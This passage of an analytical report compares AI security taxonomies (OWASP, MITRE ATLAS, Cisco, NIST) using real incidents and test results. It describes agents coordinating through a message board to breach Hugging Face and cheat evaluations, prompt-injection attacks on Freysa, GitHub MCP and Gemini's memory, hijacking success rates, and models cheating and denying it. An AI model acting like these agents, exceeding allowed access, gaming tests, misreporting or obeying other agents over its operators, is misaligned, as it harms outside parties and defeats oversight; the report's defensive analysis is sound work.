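| OWASP LLM list: excessive agency | Inferred from the definition | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| OWASP agentic list: ASI10 and ASI03 | Inferred from the definitions | Partly kept, as misalignment | Lost | Lost | Lost |
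| ATLAS: a sequence of techniques | Inferred from the tactics | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| AI RMF: all four functions | Inferred from the functions | Lost | Lost | Partly kept, as a duty to monitor and respond | Partly kept, as a duty to consider impacts |
| Cisco: Reward Hacking and Excessive Agency | Cisco | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Control incident | Inferred from the definition | Lost | Lost, since one agent is enough | Kept, if earlier events have their own entries | Lost, since no outsider need be affected |

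A company could recover the motive and the victim by combining Cisco's labels with an ATLAS case study, but it would still miss the coordination between agents, which changes the remedy. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest. Another later got its own commands to run on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds joined in. A developer that reads only "reward hacking" might test its agents one at a time and never see this behaviour.

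### Does an order from another agent count as an instruction?

Some agents attacked Hugging Face at least partly because another agent had told them to. Of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators' software tagged, 25 had been directly assigned work or were doing their share of a divided task. One coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments, most of them about fooling the scorer. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken such requests as instructions, and a researcher told the team that training to collaborate might explain this.

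Under the agencies' definition, an action's classification depends on whether the operator or an adversarial source directed it. OpenAI was the operator, and its instructions restricted each agent to one specified weakness in one target. It hadn't authorised the message board or put any of these agents in charge of others. The agents giving the orders weren't hostile to those receiving them. On the most natural reading, then, the recruits' actions were uninstructed. The definition covers incidents involving "one or more agents", which also suggests that messages within the group are part of the incident rather than an outside cause.

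An analyst could object that an agent organising a break-in is an adversarial source. On that reading, the recruits were instructed but the organiser was not, so the event would still be a control incident, though one involving fewer agents. The classification might change if OpenAI had appointed the organiser through its official collaboration tool, because the assignments would then have carried some of the operator's authority, as they did in Irregular's test with the company wiki.

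Cisco's rule is harder to apply because other agents aren't on its list of outside sources that make a failure Goal Hijacking. But tool responses are on the list, and these agents received every order through a tool they used to read the message board. Under a literal reading of the rule, much of the incident could count as Goal Hijacking.

That reading goes too far for most of the agents, because their goal hadn't changed. They were still trying to get a passing score, but by forbidden means, which supports Cisco's choice of Reward Hacking. The reading works better for the agents that risked or gave up their own tasks. Coordinators persuaded some agents to run experiments that would probably make them fail but would give the others information. One agent that agreed reasoned, "We should obey collective."

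This distinction changes the fix. An agent that cheats for its own score needs better training and a test with fewer impossible tasks, but one that sacrifices its task at the request of a stranger on a message board also needs to learn not to trust unverified messages. OpenAI plans to train for both problems, but Cisco's two labels for the incident suggest only the training against cheating.

### Supply-chain attack or reward hacking?

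Some coverage treated the incident as a supply-chain problem, meaning one that reaches a company through software or services it gets from others. This has some basis, since the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in another company's product. OpenAI also uses the term "supply-chain attack" for a side episode in which agents replaced a trusted component inside its research systems with their own software. But that episode didn't contribute to the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement. Hugging Face checked its own published packages and found them clean.

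A company that accepts the supply-chain label would vet its suppliers, patch their products and verify the components it downloads. OpenAI had just done some of this. On 5 and 6 July it blocked the weaknesses it knew about in the package service, and it reported a flaw to the developer. The agents found another unknown flaw and were online again within two days. In this case, patching wasn't enough to contain agents that kept looking for a way out.

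SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* used the term "reward hacking", which directs attention to the test and the agents' training. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong forum post about the investigation, called for developers to retire ExploitGym because so many of its tasks are impossible.

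Retiring it would remove one strong temptation, but probably wouldn't stop the underlying behaviour. The agent that tried to get online on 8 May was working on a spreadsheet, not a hacking task, and had links it couldn't open.

Others described the incident as a failure of control, which again leads to different advice. Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure* argues that the law should require continuous monitoring of AI development inside companies, because an audit every six months is too slow. OpenAI has since started monitoring agents' written reasoning, and it estimates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made that estimate itself and in hindsight, but neither a supply-chain review nor a better benchmark would provide this kind of monitoring.

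### Were these ordinary security lapses?

A sceptic could reply that the incident needs no new category. OpenAI let many workloads share one credential. People had publicly exposed working Hugging Face credentials. On 19 July, agents gained further access inside OpenAI through a publicly known operating-system flaw. Dubach's summary of the design problem, "An allowed dependency became an Internet path", could describe many breaches that involved no AI. Security teams have long had controls for all these weaknesses, including network isolation, patching and limits on what each account can do.

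OpenAI partly agrees with the sceptic. It writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that the fundamentals remain as vital as ever, but adds that companies need stricter and more independent layers of defence. The sceptic is mostly right about Hugging Face, because its repairs were standard and knowing that the intruder was trying to pass a test wouldn't have changed them.

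The argument is weaker for OpenAI, because its ordinary controls did detect something on 27 June. Staff investigated the alert and correctly traced it to a hacking test. Under ordinary security categories, suspicious network activity is expected from a hacking test. Staff had also found that the agents were using the package service as a message board, but apparently had no rule that made this a reason to stop. OpenAI says the significance of the messages wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

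OpenAI argues that such behaviour doesn't always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". This argument is convenient for a company that missed several warnings, since a novel problem is easier to excuse. But OpenAI also concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it is writing rules that would make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate. Under such a rule, the staff who found the message board on 27 June would probably have had to report it, even with all other controls unchanged.

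## Which different failures end up under one label, and which single failures are split?

The Hugging Face intrusion received several labels because it combined several kinds of failure. A single label can also cover failures that need different repairs. Prompt injection and excessive agency, two of the top three entries in OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications, are examples.

### Four routes for a prompt injection

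An attacker can type an instruction to an agent, hide it in a document, put it in a tool's description, or get the agent to store it in memory. OWASP's list for LLM applications puts all four under LLM01. The vendor Respan, in its guide to the 2026 edition, describes retrieved content, tool output, images, audio and persistent memory as delivery surfaces of this one entry.

Freysa, an agent in a game, guarded a cryptocurrency fund against typed attacks. Its only rule was never to approve an outgoing transfer, and players paid for each attempt to talk it out of that rule. *ASI Tracker* (ppcvote, 2026), a GitHub user's proposal to add incidents to OWASP's log, reports that 481 attempts failed. The next one persuaded the agent that its transfer tool was for incoming money, and the fund lost about $47,000. Scanning documents for hidden instructions wouldn't have helped, because players were supposed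 to type to the agent. A better control is to enforce the rule in the system that makes the payment instead of relying on the model, as OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends for agents in general.

If the instruction is in a document, the user is usually honest and entitled to see the data, so checking the user's permissions doesn't stop the attack. The company has to limit what the agent can do with private data once it has read an outsider's text.

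An agent reads a tool's description to learn how to use the tool, so hostile text there can reach it before it opens any document. The obvious control is to review descriptions before the agent loads them and again whenever they change. OWASP's separate list for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an entry for this attack, Tool Poisoning. But Nordic APIs' *Guide to the OWASP MCP Top 10* illustrates the entry with an attack in which the instructions arrived in support tickets. Applying the narrower label to that attack suggests a control, reviewing tool descriptions, that would not have found the instructions.

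An instruction or false fact can stay in an agent's memory after the document that put it there is gone. The company must therefore delete the stored entry as well as prevent new ones, for example by asking the user before the agent saves anything.

| Where the text is | Control that helps | OWASP agentic list | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed by a user | Enforce permissions outside the model | ASI01 | Direct prompt injection |
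| Hidden in a document | Restrict what the agent can send out after reading it | ASI01 | Indirect prompt injection |
| In a tool's description | Review tools before loading and after changes | ASI04 | Poisoned agent tool |
| Stored in memory | Confirm before saving, delete false entries | ASI06 | Context poisoning, memory |

The last two columns list the entries whose definitions fit most closely, and an analyst could reasonably add others. OWASP's agentic list separates tool descriptions and memory from the rest but groups typed and hidden instructions together. ATLAS separates all four. The security company Zenity, which worked with MITRE on 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents, also describes separate entries for poisoning an agent's memory and poisoning a single chat thread. Starting a new thread should remove the thread poisoning but not the memory poisoning.

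Chu argues more broadly that sorting threats by attack type doesn't show a designer where to put a control. A mathematically altered input that confuses the model and a document that poisons an agent's memory can both be labelled "adversarial inputs", but the first needs a defence in the model and the second needs one in the software that manages memory.

### The three parts of excessive agency

OWASP divides excessive agency into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Its example is an assistant that summarises a person's email using an extension that can also send messages. A hostile email makes the assistant search the inbox and forward sensitive information to the attacker. The developer could switch to an extension that only reads mail, log in with read-only access, or require the user to press "send" on every message.

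Any of these three fixes would prevent the theft, so an engineer who saw only the label "excessive agency" could choose correctly without knowing more. But this is mainly because the assistant didn't need to send email. In other examples in the same entry, an engineer with only the label would be more likely to choose a fix that doesn't work.

One label can cover failures that need different fixes, so an engineer who knows only the label could easily fix the wrong part. For example, an extension that should read only the current user's files might log in with an account that can open everyone's. Removing functions wouldn't help, because the extension needs to read files. Asking the user to approve each file wouldn't reliably help either, because the user may be the one trying to see other people's files. The developer needs to give the extension a narrower account. Another extension might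 delete a user's documents without asking. If deletion is part of the service, the extension needs both the function and the permission, but it lacks a confirmation step.

OWASP also applies the category regardless of why the model went wrong, whether from a badly worded request, an injected instruction or a compromised fellow agent. Grouping these causes together does little harm when the agent has a permission it doesn't need, because removing the permission works whatever the cause.

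The agentic list doesn't restore the three parts of excessive agency. Speakeasy's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10, explained* finds excessive agency spread over four of the list's entries (goal hijack, tool misuse, unexpected code execution and rogue agents), each requiring different enforcement. Those entries mostly describe what went wrong while the agent was running, whereas the three parts describe what the developer set up badly. The extension with access to everybody's files would fit best under ASI03 (Identity and Privilege Abuse), which is not among Speakeasy's four.

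### Do the labels fit OWASP's own examples?

In their launch post for the agentic list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the GitHub MCP exploit as an example of a supply chain vulnerability, the Amazon Q compromise of tool misuse, and an attack on Google's Gemini of memory poisoning. All three involved a planted instruction. The GitHub exploit would fit better under tool misuse, and the Amazon Q compromise under supply chain vulnerabilities.

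#### GitHub MCP

GitHub's MCP server lets an agent work with a user's code repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test with a user who had one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing instructions for an agent. When the user asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, it copied information from the private repositories into the public one, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America. By default, the agent's software asks the user to approve each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

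The attack through the GitHub MCP server worked with fully trusted tools, and Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code was not at fault. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, also attributes the attack to prompt injection rather than a bug. A company that responded to the label "supply chain" by vetting its MCP server would therefore have found nothing wrong. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs and letting it use only one per session. OWASP's incident log lists the exploit under five entries, including goal hijack and tool misuse, but not under supply chain.

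In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a partial remedy that scans data flowing between agents and public repositories for secrets such as credentials. This blocks one common route for leaking stolen passwords and access tokens, but it probably wouldn't have caught the salary or the travel plans, since neither looks like a credential.

#### Amazon Q

Amazon Q is a coding assistant that developers can add to their editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an attacker used an access token with overly broad permissions to add malicious code to the extension's repository, and an official release automatically included the code. AWS (2025) explains in a related bulletin that the attacker took the token from the service that builds the software.

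This was a clear supply chain attack, because customers received the hostile code from a supplier they trusted. AWS replaced the token, withdrew the release and told customers to update. The code included a destructive prompt, which is presumably why Sotiropoulos and colleagues thought of tool misuse. But a syntax error prevented the code from running, so no agent misused any tool. An early version of OWASP's log labelled the compromise as both tool misuse and supply chain, using the codes of an older threat catalogue. The launch post kept only tool misuse, the less useful label.

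#### Gemini's memory

Gemini can store facts about a user and recall them in later conversations. It usually does not save anything while processing untrusted material. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, by Johann Rehberger, describes a document that got around this safeguard by delaying the save until the user's next reply. Gemini then treated the save as the user's own request and stored false information about the user.

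"Memory poisoning" is a good label here because it suggests two of the remedies that Embrace The Red recommends, confirmation before saving and regular review of stored memories. It omits the delay, which matters to Google's engineers because their existing safeguard checked only when the document arrived. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), a record in a public incident monitor, mentions the delay, but its headline attributes the attack to hackers. A reader who counted headlines could mistake a researcher's demonstration for a crime.

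The launch post is an announcement, and its writers needed a memorable example for most entries, so they may not have meant the examples as complete classifications. Still, people learn what a category means from its examples. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison finds that the GitHub case combined private data, hostile instructions and a way to send data out. The same combination made EchoLeak possible, but the launch post puts EchoLeak under goal hijack. A reader could easily miss that restricting how the agent can send data out would help with both.

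### When one attack looks like several small problems

Nassi, Cohen and Yair describe attacks on Gemini in which an indirect prompt injection poisons the context of the current conversation, which then leads to permanent memory poisoning. They identify 14 attack scenarios in five threat classes, including tool misuse and automatic app launching, according to their abstract as quoted in Schneier's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025). The attacks rely on indirect injection through items such as emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. An analyst who labelled only the outcomes would see five different problems and could miss the shared entry point.

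The individual steps may also look harmless. In the GitHub case, anyone could post an issue, the agent was supposed to read issues, and the user had given it access to the private repositories. Publishing text in a public repository is an ordinary use of GitHub. Chu observes that agents can cause harm through a combination of authorised actions, none of which is harmful alone.

Splitting such an attack can distort a company's decisions. Suppose a leak requires three weaknesses: the agent reads text from outsiders, it can open private files, and it can publish. Each year there is a 10% chance that someone exploits this combination and causes $300,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $30,000 a year. Removing any one weakness costs $5,000 and prevents the leak.

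Suppose the company files the weaknesses under three labels and gives them to three teams. If each team counts only the damage its own weakness could do alone, it finds none, and nobody spends the $5,000. If each team instead counts the whole loss, the company's records show $90,000 of expected damage, three times the true figure. A second repair may still be worth buying in case the first fails, but the company can judge that only if it knows the three entries describe one attack.

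The order of steps in an attack also matters. In March 2025 an attacker broke into the dashboard that controlled AIXBT, a cryptocurrency trading agent, and queued two fraudulent prompts. The agent transferred about $106,000. ppcvote labelled the theft ASI03 for the stolen access and ASI01 for the prompts, and treated ASI03 as primary. That seems right, because once an attacker controls the dashboard, the agent has little chance of telling the attacker's instructions from the operator's. The first repair is therefore to secure the dashboard. Readers of press coverage that led with the prompts would have looked to a filter instead.

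A case study can avoid splitting an attack by keeping its steps in one record. PromptRiskDB's *Planting Instructions for Delayed Automatic AI Agent Tool Invocation*, a copy of an ATLAS case study, covers another Embrace The Red demonstration of the delay trick against Gemini. It lists six steps and six techniques under one case and marks it as an exercise. A company that copies the six techniques into separate spreadsheet rows splits the attack again.

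The early steps of an attack are especially easy to dismiss. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, writes that attackers increasingly study an agent's tools and limits before they exploit it. Meiri's employer, Akamai, sells a product to detect such activity, but the point is reasonable. A company might record this probing as a minor case of hidden context exposure and a later theft as prompt injection, without connecting the two.

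### How consistently do people assign these labels?

The best agreement figures for OWASP's categories look high. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), two authors independently labelled 100 randomly chosen GitHub security advisories with one or more categories from the 2025 list, or "miscellaneous" if none fitted. Their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa and 0.95 on Gwet's AC1. Both measures correct for chance agreement but estimate it differently, and kappa tends to be lower when most items don't belong to a category.

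Suppose two annotators put the same 6 advisories out of 100 in a category, each adds 2 that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 90. They agree on 96 of the 100. Each used the category 8% of the time, so kappa puts chance agreement at 0.08² + 0.92², or about 0.85, while AC1 puts it at 2 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.15:

kappa = (0.96 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.73

AC1 = (0.96 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.95

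These invented annotators produce almost the same two figures as the real ones. But they agreed on only six of the ten advisories that at least one of them put in the category. So an AC1 of 0.95 doesn't mean a company can rely on 95% of its "excessive agency" labels. The study's annotators also had a detailed guideline, and advisories about software packages are probably easier to classify than long incidents involving agents.

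*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes labelling on a larger scale, with three language models voting on labels for 6,639 incidents. The researchers used the labels to test how well the experts' ranking in OWASP's 2026 list holds up. The vote assigned each incident to one of 20 candidate categories or marked it as out of scope. The researchers checked the precision of the labels by hand for the 6,297 incidents from security databases, but not for the 342 from a collection of news reports about AI harms. Voting can correct an error by one model, but not an error that all three share. Even a correct label leaves out part of an attack like the one on AIXBT if the attack has to go into a single category.

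Detailed studies of failures often allow several labels per incident. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) does so for coding agents because many incidents involved more than one failure mode. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) maps each incident within its scope to one or more entries in OWASP's agentic list and marks incidents that the list doesn't cover. Keeping several labels on one record avoids counting an attack more than once, but the labels alone don't preserve the order of events.

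Contributors to OWASP's log have more discretion. Under its guidelines, they are asked to analyse incidents as agentic threats and not just as prompt injection or data leaks, so ppcvote avoided using ASI01 as a catch-all. The guidelines encourage more informative labels, but they also partly determine how many incidents appear under each entry.

### The case for merging

Fewer categories can make labels more reliable. In 2026 Cisco merged prompt injection with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its own restrictions. The two had been separate objectives in the first version of its taxonomy. Cisco argues that five researchers asked to classify the hardest attacks would probably give different answers, and that detectors become less reliable when trained to separate such similar categories. Cisco doesn't publish a test of how often researchers agree, but the winning player's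 message in Freysa fit both categories, because it injected an instruction to move money and got around the agent's one restriction.

Suppose analysts agree about 60 of 100 attacks and guess between the two labels for the other 40. Two analysts will then agree on about 80 attacks. Merging the two labels raises their agreement to all 100. This helps a detector that only has to decide whether to block a message, because it no longer has to learn a distinction that analysts can't make consistently.

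Cisco kept the distinctions that matter for defence one level down, in techniques that are still separated by the source of the input. An engineer can tell from the technique label whether the hostile text came from a user or a document. If a crosswalk drops that label and keeps only "Goal Hijacking", that category merges even more failures than LLM01 did in the examples above.

The test is again whether the missing distinction would change the remedy, and the answer can differ between readers of the same label.

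| Findings under one label | Does the distinction change the remedy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injections and jailbreaks, for someone building a detector | Usually not | Passes |
| Injections and jailbreaks, for someone investigating an incident | Yes, the source of the text matters | Fails without the lower-level label |
| Typed, document, tool and memory injections | Yes, each needs its own control | Fails |
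| Instructions hidden in text, images or audio | Only if the defence is a filter | Passes if the company limits the agent's actions |
| Unneeded functions and unneeded permissions | Often not, since removing either can prevent the harm | Usually passes |
| Missing approval and excessive permissions | Yes, if the agent needs its permissions to do its job | Fails |
| Accidents and attacks that use an unneeded permission | No, removing it prevents both | Passes |

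In most merges that pass, the fix is to remove an ability the agent doesn't need, which works even if the analyst has misunderstood the attack. Merges fail more often when the agent needs the ability for its work. An agent that handles a company's email has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so its operator can't remove either function and needs to know how a hostile instruction arrived.

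## Do ranks and severity labels match what was measured?

Many companies that can't fix everything at once will start with whatever a framework ranks highest. The ranks match the measurements only loosely. Prompt injection tops OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications, but it wouldn't have made the top ten if the ranking had been based only on recorded incidents. A rank also applies to a whole category, while agents tested for just one kind of failure have had failure rates ranging from under 1% to over 60% of runs.

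### How OWASP ranked its ten risks

Practitioners' votes still make up three quarters of the 2026 ranking, and incident data make up the rest. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the project's classifiers to assign a category. The project's leaders gave incidents a low weight so that one noisy year couldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The list is therefore still mainly a survey of expert opinion, corrected where it differs widely from the incident data.

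The practitioner and incident rankings differ most on misinformation, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by the security vendor Invicti. Practitioners placed it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents. It ended up seventh, two places higher than in the previous edition, and Invicti thinks it should probably be higher still.

Prompt injection has the opposite problem, with the most votes but few incidents. OWASP, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, explains that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but the same argument could explain away a low count for any risk that experts worry about. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working, which is hard to believe because attackers in tests broke every leading model they tried.

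Other explanations are at least as plausible. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products, and a company whose agent obeyed a hostile email may have no product flaw to report. OWASP's classifiers also gave each incident a single category, so they may have counted an injection that leaked customer data as sensitive information disclosure.

The published order also doesn't show how large the differences between entries are. Invicti writes that votes and incidents fully agree on sensitive information disclosure, which is second on the list. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, disclosure would score 2. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, so it would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and disclosure would be at the top. OWASP presumably combined something finer than ranks, such as each entry's share of the votes, where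 prompt injection had a big lead.

### Why did excessive agency rise?

Excessive agency moved from sixth to third mainly because companies now use far more agents. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but by 2026 agents with memory, tools and file access were the norm. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record match most clearly. Its new rank therefore has better support than prompt injection's first place, although Bargury's company sells security for agents.

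The rise doesn't show that agents have become less reliable, because incidents can also increase when companies run more agents. Suppose companies run 1,000 agents one year, and 1% of them do serious damage by using a permission they didn't need. The next year companies run 10,000 agents, and only 0.5% do such damage. Incidents go from 10 to 50 even though each agent is half as likely to cause one. That increase is a good reason for a regulator to pay more attention to the problem, but it doesn't show that the risk has grown for a company with the same few agents as before.

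A fall in rank is just as ambiguous. Improper output handling, in which software uses a model's output without checking it, dropped from fifth to last while OWASP widened the category. The category now covers programs that automatically load outside links in that output, which is how EchoLeak got data out of Copilot. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, describes the drop as "a relative move on a crowded list". A customer would be wrong to remove output checks from its questionnaire because of the new rank.

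Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects to the high rank of excessive agency. He argues that an agent needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security flaws, so restricting it could leave a company less secure. This is a fair warning against removing permissions indiscriminately, but a weaker objection to the rank, because OWASP's category covers only powers that the agent's task doesn't require. A repair agent that needs to change code would keep that permission, but it doesn't need access to payroll data.

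### A ranking with a formula

The CWE Top 25, a yearly list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, shows what a ranking looks like without a vote. MITRE calculates it from public vulnerability records. Each record links a flaw to a type of weakness and usually has a severity score from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the system behind EchoLeak's scores of 9.3 and 7.5. The formula multiplies frequency by severity, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1:

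frequency = (records for this weakness − fewest for any weakness) / (most − fewest)

severity = (average score for this weakness − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

danger = frequency × severity × 100

In an invented year, the rarest weakness has 1 record, the most common has 4,001, and severity scores run from 2 to 10. A weakness with 1,001 records and an average severity of 8 has a frequency of 1,000/4,000 = 0.25 and a severity of 6/8 = 0.75. Its danger score is 0.25 × 0.75 × 100 = 18.75.

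Anyone with the same records can repeat this calculation and dispute a particular number, which isn't possible with a vote. But the single score loses information. A weakness with 2,001 records and an average severity of 5 has a frequency of 0.5 and a severity of 0.375, so it also scores 18.75. This weakness is common and moderate, while the earlier one is fairly rare and serious. A hospital that can tolerate many small faults but no disasters would want to tell them apart.

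OWASP would benefit most from a severity factor when ranking misinformation. The quarter of its ranking based on incidents appears to count them without weighing their severity. Invicti gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who spends three hours on a vulnerability that a model made up. A plain count would give that incident the same weight as the theft of a customer database. If most misinformation incidents are similarly minor, the practitioners who ranked misinformation low were less mistaken than the count makes them appear.

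However, the CWE formula wouldn't settle the argument about prompt injection. It depends on the same kind of public record, so it would also give a low score to an attack that companies rarely report.

### The same agent at 11% and 81%

A controlled test avoids the reporting problem, but its result depends heavily on who attacks. The clearest demonstration dates from January 2025, when the US government tested an agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was then among the best at resisting hijacking. Hijacking is indirect prompt injection that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the test, which used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the material it reads contains an instruction to do something else.

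The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. NIST's staff and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one random set of user tasks and measured them on a different set, so they hadn't just tuned the wording to the test. The attacks also worked in the three other simulated environments, which they weren't designed for.

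The agent and its OWASP category were the same before and after. A supplier that had reported the 11% would have described known attacks accurately, but given its customers a poor idea of what a determined attacker could do.

NIST also reported separate results for five attacker tasks, which the agent carried out 57% of the time on average. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to download and run a malicious script. The most elaborate was to send the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The script attack succeeded often and could do great damage, because it gives the attacker a foothold for almost anything else. The file theft rarely succeeded, but NIST warns against ignoring it because it would do much more harm than a stray email. No single severity label for "agent hijacking" fits all of these tasks.

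### When do repeated attempts add up?

Even an accurate success rate can be falsely reassuring if it refers to a single attempt. An attacker can send 100 emails for almost no money, and if each has an independent 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The calculation is wrong if the 2% is an average over agents that differ in vulnerability. In the extreme case, 2% of agents obey the attack every time and the rest never do. An attacker who sends 100 emails to one agent then has a 2% chance of success, while one who sends a single email to each of 100 agents has about an 87% chance. The attempts are also not independent if the operator blocks the sender after three suspicious emails, which lowers the chance of success, or if the attacker learns from each refusal, which raises it.

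NIST's repeated tests show how far off the simple formula can be. When the testers tried each of the five tasks 25 times, average success rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, success within 25 attempts would have been practically certain. Both figures fit a simplified case in which four tasks each succeed 71% of the time and the fifth never does. Average success is then 57% on one attempt and close to 80% within 25, because the four tasks almost always succeed at least once and the fifth still fails. It matters to the company whether that fifth task is the harmless email or the theft of its files.

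### One label, very different agents

Newer tests have involved many more attackers. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model.

That result is important, but readers can learn little from it about any one model. If participants had spread their attempts evenly, each model would have faced about 19,000. A model with one successful attack, a rate of about 0.005%, would get the label "vulnerable to prompt injection", and so would a model with thousands. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones weren't always more secure. A buyer could therefore reduce the risk by choosing a different model, but nobody would learn that from the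 rank of prompt injection.

Counting successes also stops being useful when attackers get too good. In an agent challenge that Gray Swan ran with the UK institute, the top five participants each achieved 924 unique breaks, which suggests that they had all reached the maximum. The organisers had to rank them by speed instead.

In the contest with 13 models, some attacks worked on many models, and those that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones. A company that has a weaker model check a stronger one's work therefore shouldn't treat their failures as independent and multiply the two failure rates, because an email that fools the stronger model may well fool the weaker one too.

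#### Cheating in 0.8% or 62.8% of runs

The spread is even wider for reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, reports how often agents on 20 models cheated in ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) puts the rate for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%.

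Faisal describes these scores as percentages of scenarios, but there are only 25 scenarios, so a single one would be 4%. Gray Swan's figure is the share of runs, averaged over the scenarios. The difference matters because the testers ran each variant of a scenario five times, and an agent may cheat in only one of those runs. The lowest score may therefore reflect very few cases of cheating, and one or two more could have doubled it, but such a small change could not explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

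An invented company shows why the gap matters. It can have a person review each finished task for $5, an undetected cheat costs it $100, and the reviewer catches every cheat. If its tasks resembled Gray Swan's, the sums would be:

| Model | Cheating rate | Expected loss per unreviewed task | Is the review worth $5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $0.80 | No |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $8.00 | Yes |
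| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $62.80 | Yes |

All three agents would have the same entry in a risk register, whether the company uses Cisco's "Reward Hacking" or OWASP's "Rogue Agents". The company would learn from the label that cheating is possible, but it would need the rate to decide whether to pay a reviewer. The rate in the last row is probably a reason to change models.

The rate doesn't measure how bad the cheating is. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent told to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. That is worse than a flattering test score, but each counts as one run. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a concern that small-scale cheating predicts worse behaviour when more is at stake. The tracker's percentages don't test this. InternetUA's *Агенти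 OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker, gives the concern some support. It says Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

#### The conditions behind a cheating rate

Other measurements of cheating give quite different results, partly because they measure other things. The UK institute tested five models on hacking tasks in July 2026. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. This spread is much narrower than Gray Swan's, but all five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents also took the top seven places in Gray Swan's test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026)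 reports that most of the five models wouldn't admit to the cheating when asked, so a company can't measure its own rate by asking its agents.

The instructions also make a large difference. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and checked all 1,518 records. With ordinary instructions, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. When the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under the strict prompt, so a company can't assume that such a prompt will help with the model it uses.

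Earlier audits of Cybench, a standard set of hacking tasks, found far less. Kouremetis cites a NIST figure of 0.3% of records. NIST found four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which an agent solved a task with an answer it found online. Kouremetis also counted agents that read answer files in the test system or probed the software around it, and covered newer models. A severity label based on the 0.3% figure would have looked reasonable at the time but would now be badly out of date.

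### Do evidence grades and vulnerability scores help?

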